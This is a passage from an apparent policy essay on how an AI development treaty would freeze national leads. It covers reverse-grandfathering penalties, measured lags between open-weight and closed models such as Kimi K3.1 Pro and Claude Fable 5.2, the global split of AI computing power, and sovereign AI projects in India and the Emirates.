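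Costello and Grainger propose going further, with a rule they call reverse-grandfathering. The more a firm had produced, the fewer free rights it would get, so *k* would be negative. If the fishing company lost rights worth 3 for every extra tonne it caught before any limit was in force, it would catch 7 tonnes in that period, the best amount for everyone. In the 4,039-vessel version of the simulation, they estimate that this rule would raise welfare by 15% and fish stocks by 18% compared with no regulation.

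The penalty has to be larger if people doubt that the rule will come. If the fishing company thought the chance was one in ten, it would have to lose rights worth 30 instead of 3 for each extra tonne. Governments that are far from agreeing on an AI treaty would therefore have to threaten developers with very large penalties to slow them down now.

It would also be hard to tell whether a country without frontier AI had held back or had been unable to build it, whereas a fishing company that keeps a large fleet in port has clearly held back. Reverse-grandfathering would give the most rights to both kinds of country, much as the debt argument favours countries that emitted little because they were poor.

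The most productive firms would gain the least from the rule and might refuse the free rights. When Costello and Grainger simulated a version with the full penalty and no basic allowance, all 4,898 vessels did better by refusing. A firm that refuses must still buy its rights once the market opens, because the government has capped everyone's catch. But the United States or China could refuse the AI treaty itself, and if either did, there would be no global limit.

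## How large and lasting a frozen lead would be

A country has less reason to refuse a treaty if the lead it freezes is small and anyone can download a model nearly as good as the leaders' best. It has far more reason to refuse if a short lead grows over time, or if the leaders can cut everyone else off.

### How far behind the other models are

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a single score. For each day, it takes the best Chinese model and works out how long ago the best American model was at about the same level. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka 2026) does much the same for open-weight models, using a different index. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares only hacking skill.

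| What is compared | Period | How far behind |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese and American models (Epoch AI) | 2023 to December 2025 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Open-weight and closed models (Epoch AI) | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Open-weight and closed models, hacking only (AISI) | June 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Open-weight and closed models, hacking only (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
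| Best open-weight model and closed models (Raschka) | 3 December 2026 | 93 days |

Comparing China with the United States gives much the same result as comparing open-weight models with closed ones, because nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the best American ones are closed.

The model that was 93 days behind is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. The lag grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open model, so by 3 December it was 93 days. The best public model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. A halt on 3 December would have fixed the gap at 31 points, or about three months of progress, for as long as the halt lasted.

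The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, so the best model a country can run on its own computers comes from China.

The size of the measured gap depends heavily on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts the gap at 4–6 months on tests whose questions are public and 8–10 months on tests whose questions are secret. Developers may have trained on the public questions, by accident or on purpose, so the longer figure is probably the better guide. The 2.7% gap in Stanford's AI Index, which Caixin Global (2026) describes as near parity, is harder to convert into time. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 8% below Claude Fable 5.2, a gap that represented three months of progress. If models were improving more slowly, the same gap might take years to close.

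A model's rank also depends on which ranking is used. In October, Kimi K3.1 Pro was behind only Claude Opus 5.5 on one widely used index, according to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026). But it came 13th in a ranking based on more than 17,500 sessions in which people gave AI agents real work, according to *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026).

A short lag in general ability can also hide a big difference in one skill. By Raschka's count, Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K3, was 95 days behind when its weights came out. In July, British and American government testers examined its hacking ability, including whether it could turn a known software flaw into a working attack (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports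 that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for leading American models. A rival government would care more about that difference than about the 95 days.

Open models can still do serious damage. In an October experiment listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, researchers gave GLM-5.3, another Chinese open-weight model, security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned these fixes into working attacks for about $1,000 each.

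### Who has the computing power

Countries differ much more in computing power than in the quality of their best models. Epoch AI estimated in October that the United States had acquired 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022, and 78% of what was added in the first half of 2026. China had about 10%, according to the Taiwanese news service 商傳媒. China's share of the number of chips was higher, about 18%, but many of its chips are less powerful. Epoch AI relies mainly on customs records, since manufacturers package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan.

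Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Its count leaves out smuggled chips and assigns each chip to its owner's home country, even if the data centre is abroad. A treaty would have to specify whether an American company's data centre in Malaysia counts as American or Malaysian.

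Wu Hequan, of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, put the US share of global computing capacity at 46% and China's at 21%, and expected China's to reach 30% by 2030 (Li 2026, *China's share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030*). Wu may be counting ordinary computing as well as AI chips. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes China's share will rise only from about 11% to 15% by 2031.

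Anthropic, which would profit from a larger American lead, cites an estimate that Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It also cites a study in which stricter controls would give the United States about 11 times as much computing power as China. Figures from Epoch AI, which has no such stake, imply that the ratio is already about seven to one.

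Keeping this advantage requires buying more chips continually. Emberson found in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's AI computing capacity has doubled about every seven months since 2022. If that continued, the chips in use today would make up about 9% of total capacity in two years. Under a treaty that stopped large training runs but not chip sales, latecomers should therefore care less about who has chips now than about who will be allowed to buy new ones. A treaty that also froze the stock of chips would roughly preserve the present division of computing capacity.

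### What narrows a lead

Published weights help latecomers most directly, but only if they have the hardware. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters and takes up about 1.4 terabytes even when compressed. Holding it in memory would take about 18 of Nvidia's H100 chips. That is slightly more than the MIRI draft would allow outside a monitored facility, so even a country that only wanted to run the model might have to accept inspectors.

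Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier models within a year. If that held until a halt began, a clinic could use a desktop computer to run a model roughly as good as the previous year's best. A halt on efficiency research would stop further gains of this kind.

How much latecomers gain by copying is more disputed. Anthropic says Chinese laboratories have stayed close partly through large-scale training on the outputs of American models. 佘 (2026) reports in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* that Moonshot attributes Kimi K3's progress to its own new architecture. 佘 adds that Kimi K3.1 Pro was a clear improvement even though American companies had by then tightened their defences against copying. This is evidence that Chinese developers can make progress without copying, but Moonshot could have collected outputs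 before the defences were tightened.

A treaty's rules on further training could also matter a great deal. Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro by changing part of Kimi K3's design and training it further, and the new version ranked higher than the old one in the ranking of real work. If a treaty allowed this kind of training, latecomers could keep improving published models after a halt. Leaders could do the same with their closed models, and they have more chips for it.

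### What widens a lead

Anthropic argues that a lead in computing power compounds. A company with more chips can run more experiments and find better algorithms, and as AI takes over more of the research, the company with the best AI improves fastest.

Faster progress does not by itself put a latecomer further behind in time. Suppose each country in the worked example gains 14% a year instead of 14 points, because better AI speeds up research. After five years the leader scores 193 and the latecomer 154, so the gap has grown from 20 points to 39. But the latecomer still reaches every level 1.7 years after the leader, because both grow at the same rate. The lag lengthens only if the latecomer progresses more slowly than the leader did at the same level, for example because it has fewer chips.

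Such a lengthening is plausible, but public data do not clearly show it yet. Epoch AI put the open-weight lag at about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026, and Raschka's December estimate was also about three months. In hacking, the lag fell from 6–10 months to 4–7 months, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Meanwhile, the American share of new computing power was rising.

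These figures cover only public models. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Axios, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026), reports that both companies have internal models far more powerful than their public ones. The true American lead is therefore longer than 93 days, but outsiders do not know by how much. If leaders stopped releasing their best models, the measured gap could shrink while the real one grew. A treaty that let leaders keep their "existing models" would also cover unreleased ones unless it excluded them.

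Chip controls may have a larger effect in future. Chinese companies have rented Nvidia chips in data centres abroad. If Moonshot lost that access entirely, it would expect the time between its major releases to double to a year or more, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The lag grows daily between releases, so less frequent releases mean a longer average lag. If every new model came out 64 days behind, as Kimi K3.1 Pro did, the average lag would be about five months with releases every six months and about eight months with yearly releases.

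Money could also widen the gap. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers may pull ahead by training directly on their users' feedback, and treats the long-run contest as mainly economic, because revenue pays for further investment. A strict halt would stop leaders from spending that revenue on stronger models, but they could still buy more chips to run their existing ones.

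### Using a model without owning one

More than a billion people use AI, and a country can use a great deal of it without leading. According to Li, the China Telecom Research Institute predicted that China would process 100 quadrillion tokens in 2026, or about 70 million per person. Tokens are the short pieces of text that models read and write.

A country that only uses AI also avoids the expense of training it. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) projected that the largest training run would cost $6.6 billion by 2028, up from $0.5 billion in 2025, and that the computers for it would cost over $20 billion. Training costs the same however many people use the model, so it would be wasteful for every country to pay for its own. A hospital in Nairobi can subscribe to the best public model and use it without any lag.

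But a subscriber can lose access, as foreign users of two frontier systems briefly did in June. Abecassis and colleagues warn that a leading country could also copy sensitive data, raise prices or degrade the service, and that its values would be built into everything that runs on its model. Countries that refuse to depend on the leading country risk falling behind in industry and defence.

How much power a frozen lead gives the leaders depends on the alternatives to their models. If an American company cut off a country that could switch to Kimi K3.1 Pro, the country would bear the cost of switching and lose whatever the American model did better. Willison gives Kimi's price as half that of Claude Opus 5.5, which also limits what the American companies can charge for ordinary work. Their advantage lies in tasks that only the best models can do. Interconnects says open models are in "perpetual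 catch-up" because closed ones keep making new and more valuable tasks possible. After a halt, closed models would stop adding such tasks, but any that open models could not yet do might remain exclusive to the leaders.

Abecassis and colleagues do not think open models are a reliable substitute. The models' licences can forbid some uses, as Meta's does for most military ones, and governments may stop companies from publishing models that become too dangerous. Anthropic says Chinese laboratories seem to be keeping their best models closed more often. This worry is serious under a rate limit, since latecomers would need a steady supply of new models. It matters less under a complete halt, because nobody can recall published weights and nobody would be building better models.

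### India, the Emirates and a joint project

Many governments want something between full independence in AI and a subscription to someone else's. *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (Joshi 2026), an essay for the Carnegie Endowment, examines India and the United Arab Emirates. In February the Emirati technology group G42 agreed to set up an AI supercomputer in India with an Emirati university and the American chip company Cerebras. The Emirates provide the money and Cerebras provides the chips. Indian rules govern the machine, and the data must stay in India.

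Joshi concludes that complete sovereignty is unrealistic for most countries, but that they need not simply depend on the United States or China and should aim for "managed interdependence". The supercomputer is a good example, because India could keep running it for years if its foreign partners withdrew, whereas an online service can stop the same day. India would still need foreign suppliers to replace the chips. The machine is small by American standards. Its planned 8 exaflops would equal roughly 8,000 H100s if the builders measure speed the way Nvidia does, while the United States had the equivalent of 1,079,000 in October 2025.

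Abecassis and colleagues want middle powers to build frontier models together, as European countries did with airliners at Airbus. They argue that, unlike importing closed models, adopting open ones or backing a national company, a joint project would give these countries both frontier models and control over them. The partners would share the cost of training models and preparing data, and try to bring home researchers who now work abroad.

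The main difficulty for America's G7 partners is keeping pace with American growth. In October 2025 they had computing power equal to 79,000 H100s, about a fourteenth of the American total. The European Union plans five large centres with at least 100,000 AI chips each by 2027, but American capacity would exceed 11 million H100s by then if it kept growing at the world's recent rate. The partners might still build one frontier model, since a single training run needs only part of a country's chips, but keeping up afterwards would be much harder.

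A halt would remove this difficulty by stopping the frontier from moving, but an acquisition ban would forbid the partners from reaching it. Countries such as Germany, Japan and India would then have a stronger complaint than countries that could not have built a frontier model anyway. A ceiling at the leaders' level would let the project go ahead, but would add one more holder of a frontier model.

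### What to measure

Better measurements could settle much of this before negotiators fix any terms:

- **The best unreleased models.** Inspectors could test each leader's strongest internal model on secret questions and record when the company finished it. If these models are a month or two ahead of the public ones, open-weight models are a fair substitute for most purposes. If they are a year ahead, latecomers would be giving up much more than the published figures suggest.
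- **The lag in months as AI does more of the research.** A steady lag would mean that latecomers were following the same path. If it lengthened on secret tests for several releases in a row, the lead would be compounding, and a rule that let leaders keep developing would be much harder to accept.
- **The cost of losing access.** Hospitals, banks and ministries in latecomer countries could do the same work for a month with the best closed model and the best open one, and compare errors, delays and costs. They should test hacking and defence separately, since Kimi K3's results there were so much worse than its general score.
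- **Chips available for running models.** Each country could estimate how many chips it would need to serve its essential users with an open model if foreign services stopped. If it has too few, published weights will not protect it, and it should bargain for chips before it bargains for the right to train.
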